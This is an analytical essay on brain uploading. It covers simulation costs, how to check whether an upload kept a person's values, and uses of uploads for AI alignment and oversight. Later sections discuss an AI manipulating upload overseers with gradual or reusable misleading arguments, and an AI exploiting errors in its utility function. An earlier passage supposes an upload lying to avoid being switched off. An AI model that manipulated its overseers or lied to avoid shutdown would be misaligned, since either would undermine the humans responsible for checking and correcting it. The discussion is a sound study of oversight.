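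Simulation has two advantages that partly offset its price. It shows every molecule at every moment, so researchers might need ten to a hundred times fewer simulation runs than experiments. Better algorithms could also make simulation much cheaper, whereas experiments would still have to wait for neurons to mature. Very capable AI would therefore help simulation more than experiments, although researchers would still need laboratory measurements to check the simulations.

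Whichever method worked, later projects could reuse the rules that people share but would still need to adjust for genetic differences that affect learning.

### The computing bill

The cost of running an upload depends mostly on its synapses. A fairly detailed model might give each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and each synapse short-term plasticity. It would move forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 steps for every second of the upload's life. Each step takes about 345 operations per neuron and eight per synapse:

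- Neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind a brain model needs. (Its advertised speed is much higher, but that applies to the dense matrix arithmetic used in AI.) Reaching the total would take about 209,000 of these chips.

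Most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical synapse receives only a few spikes a second and changes predictably in between. The software can wait for a spike and then calculate how far the synapse has recovered. Each calculation takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but at one spike a second the software does it once a second instead of 10,000 times, which cuts the work 800-fold. Neurons then account for most of the computation, and the whole brain needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, depending on overhead. In principle, 5,000 to 15,000 chips could do this.

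Memory is then the tighter limit. The computer must store every synapse's state even while the synapse is idle. That takes about 16 bytes per synapse, and the extra information needed for learning roughly doubles it:

170 trillion × 32 bytes ≈ 5.4 petabytes.

An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing all this would take about 68,000 chips. Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 chips depend on compressing the synapse data, since that many chips can hold only 0.8 to 3.2 petabytes. Storing the numbers less precisely would reduce the total to perhaps 3.5 or 4.5 petabytes. Reducing it much further would require deleting the weakest synapses, possibly most of them.

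Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after such deletions. They seem especially risky for an upload that is supposed to learn, because a later experience might strengthen a connection that does little today. If the goal is to preserve a person's values, buying the extra chips is probably better than deleting connections.

At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, and the full 68,000 would cost $136,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has more memory, 288 gigabytes, so about 19,000 of them could hold the uncompressed data, although each costs more to rent than an H100.

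### How fast could an upload think?

An upload's speed depends on how much work each chip must do to simulate each moment of the upload's life, as well as on how fast its transistors switch. Older discussions of uploading sometimes left out this work and assumed that uploads could think roughly a million times faster than people, because transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

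With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons. Updating them takes roughly 11 microseconds per step, even with less precise arithmetic. To run at human speed, the computer must finish each step in 100 microseconds. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for handling synapses and sending spikes between chips. At ten times human speed, it has only ten microseconds, which is less than the neuron updates alone require. Such a machine could therefore plausibly reach at most about five times human speed.

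This limit applies to one design. Using more chips would leave fewer neurons on each, at a higher price. The chips may also not need to exchange spikes at every step, since real signals take time to travel between neurons (1.8 milliseconds in the fly model). But a message between chips takes around a microsecond, so speeds beyond a few hundred times human would be difficult on any machine like today's. At a million times human speed, a tenth of a millisecond of brain time would last a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels only three centimetres in that time, so an upload spread across a data centre couldn't keep its parts synchronised.

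Actual simulations are far slower. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, and each second of brain activity took about two minutes to simulate.

### Could uploads become much cheaper?

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's abilities. That is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs before any savings, and about 15 H100s could supply it. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to do what a brain can do, given the right software, while an upload must do it the way one particular brain does. His estimate suggests that brains may contain a lot of detail that thinking doesn't require, but it doesn't show which detail an upload could leave out.

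Brain-inspired chips could ease the memory problem because they keep memory beside the circuits that use it. They also compute mostly when spikes arrive. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a small neural simulation of a worm on Intel's Loihi 2, one such chip. It lists memory, delays, energy use and the lack of complete biological data to check simulations against among the main barriers to larger simulations. Better chips would help with all of these except the lack of data. They might also be harder to change if researchers later found that their update rules were wrong.

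Distillation is a more drastic way to save money. Engineers would run the full upload, record its activity, and train a smaller neural network to reproduce that activity. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a replacement for each region on that region's spikes. This might work well for reproducing the next few seconds of behaviour, since the upload would quickly produce plenty of examples.

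Reproducing how someone's beliefs change over a year is much harder. The engineers might have to run the full upload for a year of its own time to get a single example, which would cost about $350 million at human speed and $40,000 an hour. They would also be putting what may be a conscious person through that year to produce training data.

If engineers trained the smaller network only on what the upload said and did, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and harder to trust in new situations. Training it on spikes inside each region would preserve more of the brain's internal structure, but would probably save less computation.

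## How could anyone check that an upload had kept the person's values?

Before trusting an upload with important decisions, people would want evidence that it had kept the original person's values. Running the upload and watching how it behaves can prove little about this, as a dispute about a virtual fruit fly showed in 2026.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, announced what he called "a real uploaded animal". In the company's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats.

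Two days later the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had joined three existing models: the fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. In each 15-millisecond step, the software turned events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, ran the brain model, read the activity of a few output neurons, and moved the body.

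The brain model did less than the video suggests. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and Eon used only a handful. Two types controlled steering, another controlled forward speed, and others triggered grooming. Controllers that could already imitate a real fly's walk then moved the legs. The engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. They described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

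Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly, but the company's technical post doesn't explain the figure. It is probably the share of correct predictions from the brain model by Philip Shiu, who now works for Eon, and his colleagues. That model had no body, and about two-thirds of the predictions were about whether stimulating one type of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis. The figure doesn't measure how well the virtual fly walks or finds food.

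Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and privately advised Eon, told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he later accused Eon of trying to steal a future victory from the scientists doing the real work.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the more technical objection that a body model with built-in walking can hide the brain model's mistakes, because it turns even a noisy, badly timed signal into a tidy step. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies would instead check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task, and whether the model has the memories or synaptic strengths of one particular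 fly.

Andregg stood by his claim when a reporter put such criticisms to him for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). He conceded that the fly wasn't a perfect replica but said there were different levels of uploading. Shiu was more cautious in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, where he agreed that the simulated fly wasn't a full copy of a real one and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

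Andregg has a point about levels. But the video can't show which level Eon reached, because a much worse brain model might have produced almost the same video.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed how serious this problem is. The researchers attached a network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body. They kept the worm network's connections fixed and trained artificial neural networks to link it to the body. These converted the fly's sensations into input for the worm neurons, and the worm neurons' activity into leg movements. The training worked by trial and error, rewarding movements that resembled a real fly's, and the simulated fly learned to walk.

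Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come mostly from the trained networks. The Transmitter reports that Eon Systems used the same kind of training, but Eon describes hand-chosen links to existing controllers. Either way, the ability to walk came mostly from outside the brain model.

Lifelike behaviour is strong evidence of fidelity only if an inaccurate model would probably fail to produce it. Suppose engineers couldn't get the speech areas of a woman's upload to work, so they added a language model, trained on her emails, to turn the upload's brain activity into sentences. The upload might then sound exactly like her even if the emulation of her brain was poor.

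An obvious control is to replace the brain model with a randomly wired network and see whether the behaviour survives. Brunton and colleagues argued that a random network would do as well as the worm's but didn't test this, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to. Another pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm network might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. A third asked how the team could have known their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. People testing an upload would face the same question, because they wouldn't know in advance whether it was faithful.

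Many later demonstrations have the same weakness. After the release of the male fly map in September 2026, programmers connected it to video games, including *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber* (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't show the connectome turning sensation into action. The *Beat Saber* player had over-learned one song and couldn't play others.

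### What a random network can rule out

A later experiment did include the random control. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They linked the model to a body through two fixed rules and trained no part of the system. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources in obstacle courses. When they randomly rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18%.

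A random control like this one can show that the wiring matters to a result, but not how much of the behaviour the wiring produces. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt what appears to be the same system and found that a hand-written rule produced the navigation. The network supplied only one number, which represented how attractive the odour was. Random wiring could make that number wrong and so ruin the navigation, even though the rest of the network contributed little.

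Muñoz Arias also tried gentler shuffles. When he swapped connections only among neurons of the same type, sugar still activated the feeding neuron at least as strongly as before. A feeding test therefore couldn't distinguish one fly's brain from a generic fly brain. For a human upload, the best control would be other people's uploads. Each upload should match the records of the person it came from better than the other uploads do.

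The number of controls also matters. If the real network is no different from *n* shuffled ones, it will still get the highest or lowest score with probability 2/(*n* + 1). That is one time in three with five controls, and getting it down to 5% takes 39. If each control cost $40,000 an hour to run, as an upload on 20,000 chips might, running 39 for a one-hour test would cost about $1.6 million.

Scanning errors may make individuals hard to tell apart. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that mapping errors in the circuit that flies use as a compass can be about as large as the differences between flies. In a pilot study of trained models of this circuit, changing every connection by 1% in the most harmful combination raised the median heading error from 3 to 21 degrees. Random scanning errors would rarely combine so badly.

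### A test for one person

If a woman will have a destructive scan in a year, her testers have that year to record everything they want to compare with the upload.

The person could start by describing a few hundred memories that don't appear in any diary, photograph or message. The testers would keep these from the upload's builders, then ask the upload about a mix of the real memories and invented events. If the upload remembered the real events and not the invented ones, it would almost certainly contain information from the person's brain. But an upload could pass this test with badly damaged values, just as people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can remember a great deal and still know the moral rules.

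To test whether the upload kept her values, she would first make the same moral judgements several times during the year, to show how often her own answers change. If she switched sides on 14% of dilemmas, as people did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, an upload that kept her values should differ from her on about 28 out of 200, give or take ten. The direction of the differences matters too. Suppose 22 of the 28 favoured sacrificing one person to save several. The total would be within the expected range, but if her own switches went equally often in both directions, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 200 tests.

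The test should include choices with real consequences, such as the task in which Gueguen's patients struggled to learn which symbol earned money for a stranger. It would still miss faults that appear only in situations the person had never faced. The upload might also remember her earlier answers and repeat them even if it no longer felt the same way, so the testers would need dilemmas she had answered long enough ago to have forgotten her answers.

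Carboncopies' proposal to compare internal activity would help detect an upload that remembered the right answers without caring about them. She could do some of the tasks in a brain scanner, and engineers could compare the upload's activity with the recordings. They might find that her vmPFC responded when a stranger won money but the upload's didn't. Brain scanners are coarse, though, so this comparison would miss faults that left a region's average activity unchanged.

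Drugs and stress could expose some of these hidden faults. During the year she might take citalopram in some sessions and a placebo in others, and repeat some tasks after a bad night's sleep. Engineers would then simulate the same changes in the upload. If citalopram made her less willing to harm one person to save several, the simulated drug should do the same to the upload. A model with faulty serotonin receptors might behave normally without the drug but fail this test.

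A failure would be hard to interpret, because the fault could be in the simulated drug rather than the upload. The test also covers only the chemical systems that the drugs affect. Citalopram's effect on moral judgement is an average across volunteers, so measuring it in one person might take dozens of sessions.

Finally, the upload would spend months learning new skills, meeting people and hearing arguments. This would test its update rules, which a few hours of questions can't do. Six months would cost about $175 million at the same hourly price.

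The fly model built by Minnick and colleagues shows why testers should also check how an upload responds to things it hasn't been taught about. With the connections as mapped, after the model was trained to avoid one odour, its response to that odour fell by 18 to 19%, but so did its response to an odour it had never been trained on. The learning became specific only after the researchers reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength. A test using only the trained odour would have missed the effect on the other one. Likewise, if someone betrays an upload, testers should check that it still trusts everyone else about as much as before.

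Because an upload is software, testers can measure how sensitive all these tests are. They could copy the upload, weaken one type of serotonin receptor by 5% throughout the copy's brain, and see whether colleagues who didn't know about the change could detect it. If the colleagues couldn't, an upload could pass the tests and still have a fault of that size. This partly answers the eLife reviewer's question, though it works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

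### Self-reports, slow errors and growth

Once the scan has destroyed the woman's brain, nobody can ask her anything new. If a war began a month later and the upload supported it, her friends could only guess whether she would have supported it too. Before the scan, they could at least test how well they guess by predicting her answers to other questions.

An upload's own report would not settle the question, although Andregg says a successful upload "should feel like you" and many people would probably be convinced by one that said it did. An upload that had lost some of its capacity for guilt would still remember being a caring person, and might sincerely report that nothing had changed. It might also lie if it expected the testers to switch it off.

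An upload's complaint that something feels wrong could be much more informative than its reassurance that it feels like itself. Suppose 95% of accurate uploads and 80% of inaccurate ones would say they felt like themselves, and an upload was equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate. If it said it felt like itself, the chance that it was accurate would rise only from 50% to 54%. If it said something felt wrong, the chance that it was inaccurate would rise from 50% to 80%.

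Slow errors would also be hard to detect. For example, a fault in the update rules might reduce an upload's concern for strangers by 0.02 standard deviations a month. After three months the change would be 0.06, far too small to see in one upload, since people's questionnaire scores typically move by about 0.71 in six weeks anyway. After ten years it would be 2.4, enough to turn an unusually kind person into an unusually callous one. If every upload had the same fault, testers could average their scores, but they would need about 560 uploads to detect the change reliably after three months.

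They could also run one copy ahead of the others. At five times human speed, it would live through ten years in two, and its problems might serve as a warning. This would work best if it led much the same life as the copies it was meant to protect.

Even when testers notice a change, they may not know whether to object. An upload that becomes a vegetarian after six months may have thought carefully about animals, or a fault may have made it find meat disgusting. To find out, testers could start several copies from the same state and give only some of them the arguments for vegetarianism. If only those copies changed, the arguments probably mattered. If they all changed, a fault would be more likely, though they might all have reached the same conclusion without being given the arguments.

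This experiment can't settle the matter, because a faulty upload might be too easily persuaded. The original person could help by writing down beforehand which kinds of change she would welcome. For instance, she might accept any conclusion she reached by reading and arguing, but not a loss of sympathy, however good the reasons for it sounded. Her instructions would be most useful for checking whether the upload's values had changed as hers would have, which is the hardest sense of preservation to test.

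### What animal trials could settle first

Researchers could answer some of these questions with animals. For example, they could train each of ten mice to prefer one of two odours, chosen by coin toss, and then scan the mice's brains. A separate team, who didn't know which odour each mouse had been trained to prefer, would build and test the uploads. If all ten uploads preferred the right odour, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of guessing all ten is one in 1,024.

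This would show that a scan can preserve an individual's learned preference, which the fly demonstrations don't show. Minnick and colleagues trained a fly that was already software, and Eon's fly combined models based on several different animals. Researchers could try the experiment on flies first, because they can already map a fly's brain.

Mice have other advantages. Researchers can record from a mouse's brain much more invasively than from a person's, and they can keep its genetically identical relatives for comparison after the scan. Mice usually live two or three years, so an upload could run for a whole natural lifetime, long enough for many slow errors to appear. Researchers could also test social drives, for example by checking whether an emulated mouse seeks more company after time alone, as real mice do.

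According to The Verge, Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years of its March announcement. That seems very optimistic, given the state of brain mapping.

Successfully uploading a mouse would make a human upload more plausible, but it couldn't show that the human upload would respond to moral arguments as the original person would. It also wouldn't help much with interpreting what an upload says about itself.

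### Failed uploads that might suffer

Testing could harm uploads if they are conscious. Andregg says Eon takes that possibility seriously even for its virtual fly, and wants to give the fly a rich environment. He later told The Verge that he and his colleagues think the fly is conscious in a limited sense. When people worried that the game demonstrations were torturing virtual fly brains, Mineault replied flatly that the brains aren't conscious.

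Neither of them has a test that could settle it. Mineault is probably right about the current models, which leave out most of what a fly's brain does, but the possibility would be much harder to dismiss for a detailed emulation of a mouse or a person.

A failed human upload might wake up in pain, panic or delirium. If the fault affected its speech, it might have no way to tell anyone. Programmers usually fix software by running it, watching it fail and trying again, but with an upload every failure might be a terrible experience for somebody. Several of the most useful tests would make this worse, because they involve stress, drugs or deliberate damage to copies.

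Some precautions seem clearly worthwhile. The first runs could last only seconds, and software could stop them if activity in the circuits for pain or fear rose too high. The person could decide before the scan when the testers should give up, and the upload should also be able to ask them to stop. The testers could save a failed upload instead of deleting it, in case someone later learned how to repair it. If they promised to do this, the upload would also have less reason to hide its problems.

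Short runs can't reveal errors that take years to appear, so a project that wanted to be sure an upload's values were stable would have to run it for a long time before knowing whether it was well. Animal trials would reduce the number of failed attempts on people but might make animals suffer instead. The original person can agree to a long run before the scan, but the upload would be the one to live through it and might no longer agree.

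## How would uploads amplify human decision-making?

An upload that passes its tests and agrees to work thinks no better than the original person did. But because it is software, its operators can do things with it that nobody can do with a living person.

### What software gives a mind

The simplest advantage of uploads is that they can be copied. Training a good researcher takes decades, but Salamon notes that a digital mind can be copied onto all the available hardware as fast as other software. She also expects copies of one person to have fewer coordination problems, since they start with the same aims. They would still have to tell each other what they had learned, and if fifty copies each wrote a page a day, each would have 49 pages to read daily.

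Running uploads faster helps with work that has to be done in order, such as learning a subject, where extra copies are little use. Early uploads might run at up to five times human speed, for the engineering reasons given earlier.

Operators could also save an upload's state and restore it later. Salamon suggests saving yourself at a moment of peak productivity and returning to it when you feel different. An upload that restarted every morning from the same rested state would never need to sleep, but it would lose its memories of the previous day. Daily restarts would therefore suit short, self-contained jobs such as checking a contract.

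Operators could restore an upload to the same saved state and ask it a question many times, changing only the random noise in the model. A living person would remember having been asked before. Suppose 100 runs consider whether to approve a risky drug trial. If 97 approve, the judgement is firm, but if only 55 do, it is close to a coin toss. A living person asked once might sound sure in either case. Operators could also reorder the evidence to see whether the verdict changes.

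Repeated runs would be easy to abuse. If a bad plan has a 10% chance of approval on each run, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval to show the public, so an honest project would have to publish every run.

Benson-Tilsen adds that engineers could read every internal state of an upload, whereas neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living brain. He acknowledges that engineers wouldn't necessarily understand the states they read.

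Engineers could also test small improvements by changing some copies and leaving others alone, though they would need many of each, since even unchanged copies would diverge over time. The change might be biological or just a better way of teaching statistics, and if it worked, they could apply it to every copy. Benson-Tilsen points out that an emulated brain also isn't limited by the size of a skull, though someone would still have to work out how to make it smarter. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmers' term for a program too tangled to change safely with ease.

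### Copied researchers

The job that alignment researchers most often mention for uploads is alignment research. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents uploading as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because it would "simply" run the researchers faster. The dialogue compares this with Superalignment, OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment scientist, and suggests that an upload might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

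A project would scan a few good researchers and copy them. Some copies would work on problems and others would check for mistakes, while living colleagues ran any physical experiments. Fifty copies running at five times human speed would do 250 person-hours of thinking every hour. At $40,000 an hour for each copy, this would cost $2 million an hour, or $8,000 per person-hour. If the copies spent two-thirds of their time sleeping and resting, as people do, each hour of work would cost $24,000.

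Salamon imagines a country that is four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If its uploads ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures. At five times human speed, they would still have 20 years.

But if 30% of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, making the other 70% five times faster makes the whole project only 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/5) ≈ 2.3 times faster. The four-year lead would then be equivalent to about nine years of research at normal speed.

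Salamon sees a benefit in this waiting. She cites a joke by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, as computers improve. Uploads would speed up along with their computers, so to them computers would stop getting faster. A month-long training run would feel like five months to an upload running at five times human speed, giving it more time to think about what the new AI was doing. The uploads could also use their time to build dangerous AI sooner.

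Copies are most useful when a right answer is easy to recognise. If each copy independently had a 5% chance of finding a proof, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of fifty copies found it. Real copies would do worse because they would tend to try the same ideas. They would also help less with much of alignment research, because it ends in judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a system is safe enough to release.

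### Trusted overseers

Uploads could also supervise AI systems. An AI would propose actions, and software would send the riskiest ones to a panel of uploads. Each member would read the proposal and vote, and the operators would then reset the members to their saved states before the next case.

Salamon describes a similar approach. Operators could test an uploaded person, restart them from the beginning, test them again, and place them in a carefully designed role. The whole system might behave more predictably than any individual in it. She illustrates the idea with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard can watch every inmate, and acknowledges that moral objections might rule out the approach.

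Restoring the overseers to a saved state after each case would protect them from fatigue and from an AI that tried to win them over gradually. However, an overseer who forgets every case can't notice that the AI changes its story slightly from case to case, so some members of the panel would have to keep their memories. Copies also share weaknesses, so an argument that fooled one would probably fool the others, and an AI that found such an argument could reuse it.

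At $8,000 per person-hour, a five-minute review would cost about $670. Having one reviewer check each of a thousand proposals would cost about $670,000 if they all came in one day, so a project could afford to check only a small share of what a busy AI system does.

### Moral deliberation before irreversible choices

Some decisions may be permanent, such as what goals to give an AI that nobody can correct later. A comment on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* suggests that uploads could do a lot of thinking in a short time about the moral psychology and philosophy behind such decisions.

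A careful version would upload a varied set of people and split them into groups. The groups would read the same material in different orders, debate it for ten years of their own time, and then meet to compare conclusions. If a group's answer depended on which book it had read first, that would be a good reason not to make the answer permanent. At five times human speed, the process would take two years and cost about $700 million per upload. It would also require accurate update rules, since emulations that couldn't change wouldn't remember the debate.

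People could instead settle moral questions now and leave only technical ones to uploads. The argument for this is that people today know what pressures they are under, and they endorse their present values more than whatever values they might have after years as software. That seems right for questions people can already answer well, but it is less persuasive for those that need ten years of thought.

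### A specimen to study

An upload might be useful even if it never gave advice. Researchers could present it with moral choices, record every neuron, and then weaken a different circuit in each of several copies to see which choices changed. This experiment would compare a person with herself, rather than with other people as studies of brain damage do. AI developers might learn which internal processes make someone kind and try to build similar ones.

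The experiment has an obvious ethical problem, because each altered copy may be a conscious person with brain damage. Researchers might also learn little from it by the time it becomes possible. Language models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of what people value, and researchers can interview living people without a fatal brain scan. Anyone able to build a faithful upload would probably already know a lot about the brain's reward circuits.

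### Indirect normativity

The most ambitious proposal may not require anyone to run an upload at all. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever one particular emulated person would conclude after very long reflection. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) both outline the proposal:

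1. Researchers record one person in great detail.
2. They define a model of her mathematically, as the simplest system that would match the records.
3. They specify an imaginary environment in which the model has vast computing power and can copy itself.
4. The model reflects there, perhaps for centuries, and finally reports a utility function *U*, a rule that scores every possible outcome.
5. The AI tries to maximise *U*.

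The researchers have to specify the environment, but nobody has to run the reflection in step 4. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares *U* to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is well defined although nobody could count them. The AI would act on its best estimate of *U* and improve the estimate as it learned more. For example, it could probably work out early that *U* gives human extinction a very low score, and avoid that while it considered harder questions.

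Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The second step is a weak point because matching records of a person's behaviour may produce only a simulation, and centuries alone with a gigantic computer would be very unlike the recorded situations. A real upload would help because researchers could put its program directly into the definition. In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later said that other methods had mostly superseded this way of modelling the person. He thought the more important idea was to work out someone's considered values from what she would do in a favourable environment.

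In the same comment he played down the danger of small modelling errors, because a faulty model would make bad predictions and observations of the person would soon rule it out. That is a good answer for faults that affect everyday behaviour, but not for those that appear only after a century of reflection. He also recommended giving an AI indirect instructions, such as to do whatever people want, which could lead it to ask them when the time came and so allow it to correct a poor description of human values.

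*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the builders' seemingly technical choices would be moral ones. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but having been hungry is partly why people sympathise with the starving. The builders would also have to decide whose brain to use and how long the reflection should last, and nobody has strong intuitions about whether 200 years is better than 500.

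These choices would matter less if almost every thoughtful person eventually reached the same conclusion. According to the essay, this is possible but too uncertain to risk the future on. If the model produced a slightly wrong utility function, a powerful AI might seek out the situations where the error was largest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

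*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises Christiano for formalising a way to hand the problem of extrapolating values to a group of uploads instead of solving it. The post argues that researchers should identify the procedure by which human brains make decisions, then refine it by its own standards. But Christiano's scheme is attractive precisely because it hands over the problem. If dangerous AI might arrive soon, it makes sense to leave the philosophy to uploads, who would have more time for it.

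Another objection concerns blackmail. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano agreed it was serious, but its author withheld the details because the forum banned the topic. The danger is probably that the reflecting person would imagine other powerful agents in enough detail to be swayed by their threats. In the comments, Yudkowsky replies that blackmail threatens any AI whose designers haven't prepared for it, however they define its goal. Another commenter proposes having a team of emulated researchers define the goal, and argues that the team could notice any problem that people can notice now. That would help only if the researchers noticed the problem before giving in to the threats.

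Christiano later proposed a more modest design, which *Superintelligence 21* also describes. An "approval-directed" AI estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest rating. It has no long-term goal. The overseer could be an upload, which would have to think about each action for hours or days instead of centuries. Its builders could therefore check its ratings against those the original person gave before the scan. But the overseer can approve only of benefits he can foresee. For example, an approval-directed AI playing chess would pass over a brilliant move if the overseer couldn't see its point.

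### Fifty copies or fifty people

Most of these jobs depend on the uploads' judgement, and a crowd of copies improves judgement much less than its size suggests. Suppose each member of a panel estimates something, such as the chance that an AI system is safe, and the panel takes the average. Each estimate has an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* estimates has *n* terms for the members' own errors and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs:

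(1/*n*²)[*n* *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r* *s*²] = *s*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*).

As the panel grows, 1/*n* shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches *r* *s*², because adding members can't remove the error they share.

Copies of one person would have the same education and the same blind spots, so their errors would be highly correlated. Nobody has measured the correlation for uploads, so the figures used here, 0.9 for copies and 0.3 for varied people, are only illustrative.

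| Panel size | Error variance, copies (*r* = 0.9) | Error variance, varied people (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 *s*² | 1.00 *s*² |
| 2 | 0.95 *s*² | 0.65 *s*² |
| 10 | 0.91 *s*² | 0.37 *s*² |
| 50 | 0.90 *s*² | 0.31 *s*² |
| Unlimited | 0.90 *s*² | 0.30 *s*² |

Fifty copies would reduce the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, by only about 5%, compared with 44% for fifty varied people. On these numbers, even two varied people would have a smaller typical error than any number of copies.

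This is a strong argument for uploading several people and making fewer copies of each. Ten varied uploads would provide most of the benefit of fifty, and running ten instead of fifty would save about $14 billion a year. That would pay for a lot of extra scanning, especially since the microscopes are reusable, but each extra scan needs another volunteer who accepts that it will destroy their brain.

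Variety would help less if every upload ran on the same flawed software. If a shared fault raised the correlation among fifty varied uploads from 0.3 to 0.6, the variance of their average would almost double, to 0.61 *s*². Including living people or uploads built by separate teams on the panel would guard against this.

The formula also treats all disagreement as error, but people often disagree about moral questions because they value different things. Fifty copies of one person would still represent only that person's values, no matter how accurate their estimates were.

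### Competition from AI and from living people

The main objection to all these plans is that other ways of getting the work done need far fewer chips. The million chips that fifty uploads need could instead run between 62,500 and 125,000 copies of a large AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 10,000 copies.

Writing a 2,000-word memo takes an AI model about 3,000 tokens, which are fragments of words. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, this costs between three and nine cents. If an upload running at five times human speed needed five hours of its own time, the memo would cost $40,000. The AI estimate leaves out the tokens that models produce while reasoning, which often far outnumber those in their answers. But even if reasoning made the AI's memo a hundred times more expensive, it would cost less than $10.

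Distilling an upload into a smaller network might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it. Evolution built the brain under tight limits on energy and materials, and much of it controls a body or does other work that has little to do with writing memos. A faithful copy would inherit all this, while AI developers can design a system for the task.

Living people are also much cheaper than uploads. A senior professional might charge $200 an hour, so a panel of fifty would cost $10,000 an hour, compared with $2 million for fifty uploads. The organisers could make the living panel as varied as they liked. Its members would be slower than uploads, but AI tools could gather evidence and check arithmetic for them. Using living people would also avoid the risk that brain scanning changes their values.

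### Where a person's own judgement is the point

Defenders of uploading can reply that uploads shouldn't compete for ordinary work. If people want to know what a particular person would decide after careful thought, a cheaper AI's own answer won't tell them. This is a good reason to use an upload instead of an AI, but it doesn't explain why an upload would be better than a living person. To justify its cost, an upload must do a job that requires human judgement and also needs something a living person can't provide, such as speed or the ability to be copied or restored to an earlier state.

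Alignment research mostly doesn't need uploads. A proof or a useful experiment is just as valuable if an AI produced it, and living experts can judge whether the results are convincing. Uploads would help if people could neither trust AI to do the research nor check its work, but they would have to trust the uploads too.

Overseeing AI comes closer to requiring uploads, because the purpose of oversight is to keep human judgement in charge. But an upload five times faster than a person would be little help against an AI that takes thousands of actions a minute. The ability to restore an upload to a saved state might be more useful. Testers could give an upload an honest argument from the AI, restore it, give it a subtly misleading one, and see whether it could tell the difference. They could do nearly the same with living people by randomly dividing a few hundred volunteers into two groups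 and giving each group one of the arguments. This would measure the average effect rather than the effect on a particular overseer, which would be enough for most purposes.

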